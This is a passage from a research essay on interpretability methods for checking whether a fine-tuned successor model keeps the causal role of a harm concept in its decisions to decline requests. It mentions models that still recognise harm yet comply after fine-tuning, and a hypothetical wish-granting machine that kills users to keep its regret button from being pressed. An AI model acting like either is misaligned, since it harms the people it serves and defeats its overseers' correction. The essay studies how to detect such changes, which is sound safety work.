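| Misrepresentation | an activation can be wrong about the property | correct the activation and see whether the output improves |

A successful probe shows only that the information criterion is met. The other two criteria require interventions, although probes help measure their effects. To test use, an intervention must make every plausible probe for the property less certain but leave probes for other properties almost unchanged. If a probe gives a request a 95% chance of being harmful, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.29 bits. An intervention that moves the prediction to 50% raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Harding asks for many probes because researchers don't know how the later layers decode the information.

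Removing the information must also make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time, the intervention has disturbed something else. If we removed information about harm, we would expect the model to become less reliable at distinguishing which requests to refuse, and gibberish would not be evidence that it had used the information.

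Harding defines representation relative to a task, so the same direction can meet the use criterion when the task is judging whether a request is harmful, but fail it when the task is deciding whether to answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general account should avoid this relativity. The relativity is helpful to someone inspecting a model, though, because whether the model uses its harm representation may depend on the task. The same paper also rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that criterion redundant for its own purposes, but includes conditions close to Harding's other two criteria.

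The reversed reader is an awkward case for these criteria. If the task is to refuse harmful requests, removing the harm signal improves the refusal score from −6 to 0. The network therefore fails the use criterion for that task, even though the signal strongly affects its output. Correcting the activation wouldn't help, because it is already correct.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, would call this misuse. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that shift the apparent position of objects. The visual system still carries information about where an object is, but the person reaches to one side of it. They distinguish misuse from repurposing, in which a representation takes on a new role for a new goal, and note that the line between the two can be unclear. The reversed reader misuses the harm signal if the developer wanted the successor to refuse, but if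 someone fine-tuned the model to comply, the reader does what they intended.

### One elephant feature or two?

So far we have assumed that a concept has one direction whose content we can ask about. An example from an online discussion shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose a model represents an elephant as the sum of directions for grey, big, mammal and so on. One of its circuits takes this sum as input and retrieves the association that elephants are supposedly afraid of mice.

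Adam Newgas considered what would happen if fine-tuning taught the model which animals' names score well in Scrabble. The old circuit for animals' fears would keep reading the same sum of attributes, because the new data contain nothing about fears. Some circuits formed during fine-tuning would read a sum that also includes "high-scoring". A researcher who had labelled the first sum "elephant" would struggle to describe the second. Newgas thought a model with a separate elephant direction, independent of the animal's attributes, would avoid this problem because both circuits could read that direction.

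Another participant replied that such a model could have the same problem. Fine-tuning might shift the elephant direction slightly to reduce interference from new features. New circuits would read the shifted direction while old ones still read the original.

Suppose the old direction is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.98, 0.2), which gives a cosine of 0.98. For an elephant with activation (5, 1), both circuits read nearly the same value, 5 in the old and 5.1 in the new. For a quagga (an extinct relative of the zebra) with activation (0, 5), the old circuit reads 0 and the new one reads 1, so only the new one responds.

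Even though we know exactly what each circuit reads, whether we count one elephant feature or two depends on how much difference we are willing to ignore. The same question could arise for harm if the circuit for declining requests still read the old direction and the circuit for answering questions about harm read a new one. A harm direction computed from the successor's activations might then match neither exactly.

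### Knowing about harm and caring about it

Whichever theory of content is right, a system can understand a value without acting on it. In debates about AI safety, people express this with the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". They use it to reply to the suggestion that people could simply tell an AI to do what they mean, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what they mean.

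The reply is that understanding people's values gives the AI an accurate description of them but doesn't change the goal its developers gave it, and its choices still depend on that goal. Developers can't rely on the AI to adopt their values once it understands them, because it would also need a reason to do so.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a hypothetical wish-granting machine with a regret button. The machine acts to keep the button from being pressed, so when an unhappy user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills them. The machine's choices depend on the button, not on the regret the button was meant to detect.

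In the genie argument, developers write the goal before the AI understands much. Language models develop in a different order. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that pretraining on human text plausibly gives models concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early, although a model could have these concepts without being motivated by them. Developers can then train a model's choices to depend on a concept it already has, which may be easier than defining the concept themselves. But that dependence is trained separately, and later training can undo it. This may have happened in the models that kept their harm signal after fine-tuning made them accept harmful instructions.

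Moral philosophers debate a similar question about people. According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong must have some motivation not to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire. They point to the amoralist, an imagined person who knows which acts are wrong and doesn't care. Internalists often reply that the amoralist is only judging which acts other people call "wrong". That reply is harder to defend if the amoralist can classify new cases and argue about difficult ones as well as anyone else.

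Even if internalism is true, a model that stops declining harmful requests need not have lost the concept of harm, because internalism concerns judgements about what one ought to do. People can agree that boxing is harmful and disagree about whether it is wrong. The debate over internalism is more relevant to a representation of "I should not do this" than to a representation of harm.

Many internalists also allow other motives to outweigh a moral one. A network that complies with a harmful request because a competing signal outweighs the harm signal resembles a person whose moral motive loses to a stronger one. A network that complies because the harm signal has no effect on refusal is more like the amoralist.

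### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

The genie's goal stays the same as its understanding improves, but a goal defined in one model of the world may have no clear meaning in a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case it could no longer evaluate its goal.

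De Blanc solves this by translating the goal. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a value to each state in the old model. De Blanc constructs a map φ from each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. The value of a new state s, written U(φ(s)), is the average of U over the old states, weighted by their probabilities under φ(s).

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should let either model simulate the other. For an action x, let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of transition probabilities between states in the old and new models. Let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of what the agent's sensors report in each state. A good pair of maps makes these differences small:

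D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) and D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ)

Here D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term compares the new model's prediction with the result of translating a state into the old model, predicting there and translating back. The second compares the two models' predicted sensor readings. De Blanc sums the first term over all actions, adds the same terms with the models swapped, and searches for the maps that minimise the total.

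In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five locations. The map found by the best of ten searches matched each old end to the same end of the new corridor, and split the new middle location almost equally between the old second and third locations. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand at the old third location, the same map would give the new fourth location a value of 1 and the new middle location about 0.5.

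De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

The method can show that two sets of concepts correspond, but not that an agent's choices depend on them in the same way. The quantity that the search minimises does not include U, so an agent that wanted to avoid the right-hand end would get exactly the same φ as one that wanted to reach it. The choices stay tied to the old goal only because the designer then combines U with φ and makes the agent act on the result.

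A neural network usually has no separate utility function to translate in this way. If training changes how the network represents harm, each downstream component that uses this representation has to adapt. A perfect map between the old and new representations would not show which components had adapted.

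## What evidence would show that a value-relevant concept keeps its role?

To find out which components have adapted, an inspector has to measure what the concept does in each model and express it in numbers that can be compared.

The first part of the harm direction d's role is the set of inputs that activate it. The inspector runs both models on the same requests and records d·h for each one, scaled by the spread of that model's d·h values on harmless requests. The two models' scores should match in each category of request, including harmless requests that cause false alarms. A successor that still flags weapons but no longer flags fraud would fail, even if its average score stayed the same.

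The role also includes a response curve for each context, which shows how the output changes as the concept gets stronger or weaker. The inspector sets the strength of the direction to a chosen level s by replacing h with

h + (s − d·h)d

and records R(s), the share of requests the model declines at that level. A second curve, for a context where the user asks whether a request is harmful, records the share of "yes" answers. Setting the level is better than adding a fixed amount, because two models may start from different strengths. That was one possible explanation for the backtracking results.

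Finally, the concept's role depends on which other considerations compete with it. Two models may respond identically to harm when there are no competing considerations, but differently when the user insists or a reward is at stake.

### How close is close enough?

Two models will never match exactly, so the inspector has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. For declining, the margin might be 10 percentage points at every level of s. A margin smaller than the usual variation between two runs of the same training recipe would be too strict, since even a repeat run would fail.

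Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that a concept has kept its role. Suppose the old model declines 13 of 20 requests when the harm direction is raised and the new one declines 9 of 20. This 20-point drop is not statistically significant, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −5 to 45 points, so the concept could have lost most of its effect.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin. The models pass only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. With 1,000 requests per model and rates of 65% and 63%, the interval runs from about −1.5 to 5.5 percentage points, so the models pass with a margin of 10 points.

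Sion (2026) similarly argues in *Before the Choice* that failing to detect a representation of an option a model did not choose doesn't show that the representation is absent. The failure only limits what that instrument could have found in that set of cases. Sion also found that a threshold can be wrong even if researchers set it in advance. In one planned experiment, a pair of predictions counted as a success if both were correct, and chance was set at 25%. In simulations, predictors with no information about the target could reach 50% if their errors were negatively correlated within pairs, so Sion changed the criterion before collecting the data.

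### Six tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred probe | the old direction still carries information about harm | the direction moved, or the information is gone |
| Cross-model steering | raising the direction still has the same effect on this behaviour | changed readers, a moved direction or a different starting level |
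| Ablation | the behaviour relies on the direction as much as before | lost reliance, or a backup that hides it |
| Patching between models | the successor uses the old model's activations in the old way | changed later components, or a mixture that neither model produces |
| Path-specific patching | a named reader responds as before | this reader, or what follows it, has changed |
| Interchange interventions | one algorithm predicts how both models respond when concepts are swapped | the algorithm no longer fits, or the researchers looked in the wrong place |

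A transferred probe is a useful first check that takes little compute, but it doesn't test the downstream components that read the concept. Cross-model steering tests those components, using the two-by-two design from the backtracking experiments, but it can mislead if it pushes activations into a range that the model never produces on its own.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that combining parts of two normal activations can easily produce an abnormal one. Suppose a class of inputs has activations within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. They also found abnormal activations after three common procedures: shifting activations along a difference of means,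 replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned subspaces.

An abnormal activation is harmless if the abnormal part has no effect on later layers. But it can also trigger a computation that never occurs in normal use, and this computation may produce the expected answer. A response curve should therefore cover only activation levels that occur with real requests. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) raises a related concern that corrupting inputs with random noise may disrupt a model's normal mechanisms.

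### Ablation can hide a dependence

A model may go on declining harmful requests after ablation because other components have compensated for the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer, and some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the score of the most likely token lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

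Ablation could distort a comparison between models if one compensates more than the other for the lost signal. Suppose the harm signal contributes 6 to the refusal score in both models, but only the old model has a backup that restores 70% of that contribution after ablation. Ablation would lower the score by 1.8 in the old model and by 6 in the new one, so the new model would wrongly appear to rely more on the harm signal.

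Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation even after they removed single attention heads, in models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the division amplifies what remains.

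Even a small amplification can offset much of the drop in score from removing a head. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5 directly, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to amplify the rest by 2%. The score becomes 14.5 · 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5.

To reduce this problem, an inspector can ablate the direction twice, once normally and once with all later components held at their original activations. The second version shows only the effect that reaches the output without passing through those components, so it misses a harm signal that acts through them. Comparing the two helps, but neither is the single correct measure of the direction's importance. It's also unclear how far the two studies' results apply to concepts, since both studies removed whole layers or heads. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether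 the same effect occurs for individual features.

### Patching between models and along one path

An inspector could patch between models by inserting the old model's activations for a request for help building a bomb into the successor. If the successor then declines as the old model did, its later components can still use the old harm signal. If it complies, those components have probably changed. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), this kind of patching identifies where information takes effect, which may not be where training changed the weights.

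Combining two models can also produce behavior unlike either. In a further experiment with textbook summaries, Laubrock inserted activations from a fine-tuned Apertus model into its base model at the positions after the text. At layer 12, this lowered the base model's score to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. Checking only whether the patch moved the score in the right direction would have missed this overshoot.

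The token positions that matter can also differ between tasks. With negated statements, activations at the statement's own tokens carried most of OLMo 2's improvement. With the summaries, activations at the text's tokens carried none of the difference between the models at any layer, while activations after the text carried it from layer 12 onwards. Researchers therefore can't infer from one successful patch where to look for the next concept, or even for the same model's behaviour on another task.

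Path-specific patching narrows the test to one connection. The inspector runs the old and new models on a cake recipe, increases the activation along the harm direction, and passes the changed activation to only one component, such as a feed-forward block in layer 20. Every other component receives the original activation. If the refusal score rises by 4 in the old model and 0 in the new one, the change is either in this component or in how later components use its output. Holding those later components fixed would show which.

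However, the inspector has to know which downstream components to examine. In the toxicity experiments, the effect of training came from small shifts in about half of all feed-forward neurons. If refusal worked the same way, testing components one at a time could find no important change in any of them.

### Interchange interventions

In the strongest test, researchers write their hypothesis about the whole decision as a simple algorithm, such as "decline if the request is harmful and the answer would help someone carry it out", and specify where the network represents each part. They then swap the representation of one part between two inputs and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

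An interchange intervention replaces an internal value computed on one input, the base input, with the corresponding value computed on another, the source input. Given an alignment that links each variable in an algorithm to a part of the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every such intervention has the same effect on both. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the formal theory. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

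Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, P and Q, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. To connect it to harm, let P mean "the request is harmful", let Q mean "the answer would help someone carry it out", and let yes mean "decline". The network computes

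H₁ = 0.94P − 0.34Q

H₂ = 0.34P + 0.94Q

and declines if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above 0. It gets all four inputs right.

Suppose we think H₁ represents P. The base input is P = 0, Q = 1, which gives H₁ = −0.34 and H₂ = 0.94. The source input is P = 1, Q = 1, which gives H₁ = 0.60. According to the algorithm, changing P from 0 to 1 should make the network decline. But replacing the base value of H₁ with the source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network complies.

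The algorithm is right, but its alignment to the network is wrong. H₁ and H₂ are the inputs P and Q rotated by 20°, so rotating them back recovers P in one coordinate and Q in the other. Swapping the P coordinate then gives an output of 0.08, and the network declines as predicted.

In the same example, a successor network could keep H₁ and H₂ unchanged but decline if −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂ − 0.5 is above 0. This expression equals Q − 0.5, so the successor's decision doesn't depend on whether the request is harmful. A probe for P still works perfectly. But if we swap the P coordinate across all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, the successor's output matches the old algorithm's in 12 of them, an accuracy of 75%.

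That score is misleading because most swaps shouldn't change the answer. In the four pairs where the algorithm predicts a change, the successor's answer never changes. An inspector should therefore report those cases separately and compare overall accuracy with the accuracy a network would get by ignoring the concept.

### Can a patch create the mechanism it finds?

Geiger and colleagues find alignments with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or subspace so that swapping it produces the answers the algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a search can activate a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but doesn't in normal use.

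A toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the sum of 0 times the first, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. In normal use, the output is always x, and only the third value contributes to it, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third value changes the output to 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction that combines the first and second values equally also gives 5, because it turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This swap uses the difference between the inputs in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to change the second value, which is normally 0 but does affect the output.

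Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on a task where the model completes sentences with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Swapping a trained direction in one feed-forward layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while swapping that layer's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the trained direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the direction's effect fell to 13.5%.

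Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this last check can also reject genuine directions. In the toy network, the output weights ignore part of the third value's direction. Removing that part changes the output of the genuine swap from 5 to 1.8, so the direction that carries the signal would fail the check. They also point out that the GPT-2 intervention made the model choose the other name at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find relevant structure.

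The objection to the check seems right. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between the toy network's directions is artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. But the objection doesn't explain why part of a layer should have a larger effect than the whole layer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers an explanation for how swapping one part of an activation can change the output more than swapping the whole. The effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. If swapping the whole activation changes the score by 1 and swapping one part changes it by 3, the rest must contribute about −2. The part with the largest effect therefore doesn't necessarily represent the concept more cleanly.

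Tanyel and Ayvaz compared trained directions with whole-activation swaps at 18,221 locations in six small models. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. This difference depended largely on the training objective, which rewarded larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to reproduce the effect the network produces on its own. An inspector can use the same comparison as a safeguard. If a harm direction changes refusals more than swapping the entire activation does, the extra effect needs explaining before it counts as evidence about the concept's role.

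#### Looking for hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions used them. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", standard measures of how far an intervention moved an activation from its nearest normal neighbours did worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Checking that a steered activation looks normal is therefore not enough to show that the intervention worked through the model's usual mechanism.

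Checking downstream effects worked better. This method forces later neurons to stay within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It identified the planted pathways with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when they pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. In the three larger models, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

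In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% for one grammar task, but Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the most likely genuine directions from that search. Hidden pathways may be uncommon when researchers don't search for them, though these figures exclude any pathways the method misses. For the concept of harm, a difference-of-means direction fixed before the intervention seems safer than a direction trained to produce refusals.

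### An alignment that can fit anything proves nothing

DAS normally uses a linear map to match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, so it may miss concepts that have a nonlinear representation. A more flexible map could capture them, but the match may then reflect computation done by the map instead of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output.

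The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot solve the task. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on a version of the two-name task in language models with random weights. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained version of the largest model they tested, which has 410 million parameters. These results show that a perfect score means little unless the map is restricted, but they don't prove that concepts are linear.

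The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists for known inputs. Researchers may not be able to learn that map from limited data, and it may not work on new inputs. Testing it on new inputs is therefore a useful check, but an incomplete one, because Sutter and colleagues also measured their accuracies on held-out examples.

As a further safeguard when comparing a model with its successor, the inspector can fit the alignment on the old model and apply it unchanged to the new one. If the alignment fails there, a simple rotation may restore it. The inspector can estimate this rotation from ordinary text, without using the models' decisions about harm, and then repeat the test. Refitting the alignment to the successor's refusals would give much weaker evidence, because the new fit could adapt to the change the inspector wants to detect.

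### A hypothetical harm test

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a chat model and a successor trained further on customer-service dialogues. A harm probe from the old model has an AUC of 0.93 on both models. The developer prepares 400 harmless requests, chooses a margin of 10 percentage points, and raises activation along the harm direction to the level that clearly harmful requests normally produce.

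| Context | Old model, before and after | New model, before and after | Difference in the change | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request (share declined) | 5% → 65% | 5% → 8% | 57 points | 52 to 62 |
| The user asks "Is this harmful?" (share answered "yes") | 10% → 70% | 10% → 70% | 0 points | −6 to 6 |

The intervals are calculated as if all answers were independent. In the second row, the whole interval lies inside the margin, so the direction has kept its role in describing requests, at least at this level. In the first row, the interval lies far outside the margin. Raising the direction used to make the model decline another 60% of requests but now affects only 3%, so the direction has lost most of its role in determining what the model does.

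A developer who checked only the probe, or only whether the successor could recognise harm when asked, would have approved the successor, even if the second check included the reply-inversion test. Both contexts use the same direction, requests and increase, so the loss can't come from a general failure to respond to steering.

The result doesn't yet show what changed. The developer could narrow it down with these tests:

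| Follow-up test | Result | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Measure declining at every level that real requests reach | it rises again at higher levels | a higher threshold, or stronger opposition |
| Estimate a new harm direction in the successor and raise it | the successor declines | the signal used for choices has moved |
| Add the refusal direction | the successor declines | the link between harm and refusal is broken |
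| Add the refusal direction | the successor still complies | the fault lies after the refusal signal |
| Remove signals for obedience or a compliant persona | the successor declines | a competing signal has become stronger |
| Give each layer of both models the same raised activation | one layer responds differently | a reader in that layer has changed |
| Return that layer's weights to their old values | declining recovers | the changed weights in that layer matter |

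Several of these could be true at once. The developer should also run the tests in the other direction, for instance by putting the successor's layer into the old model and checking whether it declines less often. If the old layer restores refusals in the successor but the successor's layer doesn't remove them from the old model, the old model may have a second route to refusal that the successor lacks. Each test has the problems already described, so a random direction of the same length and an unrelated yes-or-no question would be useful controls.

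### When harm conflicts with an instruction or a reward

Even matching response curves in both rows of the table would leave out what the model weighs harm against. Suppose both models decline with probability

P(decline) = σ(2a − βs − 3)

where a is the strength of the harm signal, s is the strength of an instruction to comply, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Let β, the weight given to the instruction, be 1 in the old model and 4 in the new one.

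Without an instruction (s = 0), the two models behave identically, declining about 5% of requests at a = 0 and 95% at a = 3. When an instruction with s = 2 is added, the old model still declines 73% of requests at a = 3, while the new one declines fewer than 1%. The harm signal and its direct effect are the same in both models, but the new model gives much more weight to the opposing instruction.

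The inspector can measure this as an exchange rate by finding how strong the harm signal has to be before the model declines half the time. With s = 2, the signal has to reach 2.5 in the old model and 5.5 in the new one. If it never goes above 4 in real requests, no realistic amount of harm could outweigh the instruction in the new model.

A practical test would combine each of several levels of harm with each of several levels of pressure. The pressure could come from a system prompt that forbids refusals, a user who insists, or a statement that the model earns points for every completed task. To test the effect of training on a reward, rather than only stating one in the prompt, researchers could briefly train copies of both models in the same way, rewarding them for completing tasks, some of them harmful, and measure how quickly each copy stops declining the harmful ones. The results would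 depend as much on how easily the concept's role changes as on what that role is now.

The test also needs conflicts that don't involve harm. If the successor has become more obedient in general, it will also abandon a harmless formatting rule more readily. If it abandons only its refusals more readily, the change is specific to harm. The earlier experiments on conflicts between system prompts and users concerned format and style, so they are a useful model for these controls but not evidence about values.

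### Testing outside familiar domains

Fine-tuning may preserve a concept's effect on the kinds of request in the fine-tuning data but lose it elsewhere. An inspector who estimates the harm direction from requests about weapons and fraud should also test it on harms used in neither the estimate nor the fine-tuning. These might include a harmful request in another language, a plan to exhaust a rival's water supply, or a coding task that requires deleting safety logs. In the coding task, the model should refuse to take an action, not just to provide information.

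Equivalence has to hold in each domain separately, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. Suppose increasing activation along the harm direction raises the refusal rate by 60 points in all ten domains in the old model, but in the successor it does so in only nine and has no effect in the tenth. The successor's average increase is 54 points, which is only 6 points lower and within the margin. Testing each domain separately makes a lucky pass less likely, but it requires more data because one imprecise estimate is enough to prevent a pass.

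When the model fails in a new domain, either the direction does not respond to that kind of harm, or it responds without affecting the decision. Recording the direction's strength, d·h, alongside the answer distinguishes the two cases. If d·h is normal and raising it further has no effect, the problem is in the components that read the direction or in something downstream. If d·h is low but raising it makes the model decline, the problem is in the components that write to the direction.

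Testing in new domains also helps expose misleading interventions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that interventions often could no longer exceed the whole-activation effect when the test sentences used a different construction or template from the training sentences. A direction that changes refusals only for the sentence patterns used to find it is a poor candidate for the concept of harm.

### Which of these tests have researchers run?

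By 2026, researchers had tried nearly every technique in this programme on language models, but mostly on different concepts and different models.

| Part of the programme | What researchers have done | What is missing for harm or honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred probes | harm probes on eight successors | a preset equivalence margin |
| Cross-model steering | truth, refusal and backtracking | full response curves in several contexts |
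| Ablation | grammar, facts, persona and refusal | matched tests that account for compensation |
| Patching between models | facts, negation and learned habits | patches limited to the value-relevant signal |
| Path-specific tests | connections within individual models | the same named readers in a model and its successor |
| Interchange interventions | logic, grammar and simple reasoning | one alignment kept fixed across further training |
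| Conflicts and new domains | format conflicts, held-out kinds of harm for probes | exchange rates before and after training |

Some studies follow a mechanism through training. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) applies activation patching to Pythia models at six points in pretraining, from 1,000 to 143,000 steps, to see how they acquire grammatical mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues also measured interchange accuracy at several stages of training. Interchange tests work on larger instruction-following models too. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of about 85% for Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even outside the domain used to find the alignment.

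No study appears to have set a margin in advance and then compared the whole role of one value-relevant concept in a model and its successor. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and prove wrong. An example would be the claim that the effect of the harm concept on declining changes by no more than 10 points between the two models in each of these contexts.

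Whether a value-relevant concept keeps its role is probably easiest to test by comparing a chat model with a later fine-tune of that model. Base models often continue a prompt instead of answering it, so a low refusal rate could reflect a failure to follow the conversation. Two chat models can both decline requests and answer questions about them, so their response curves are easier to compare.
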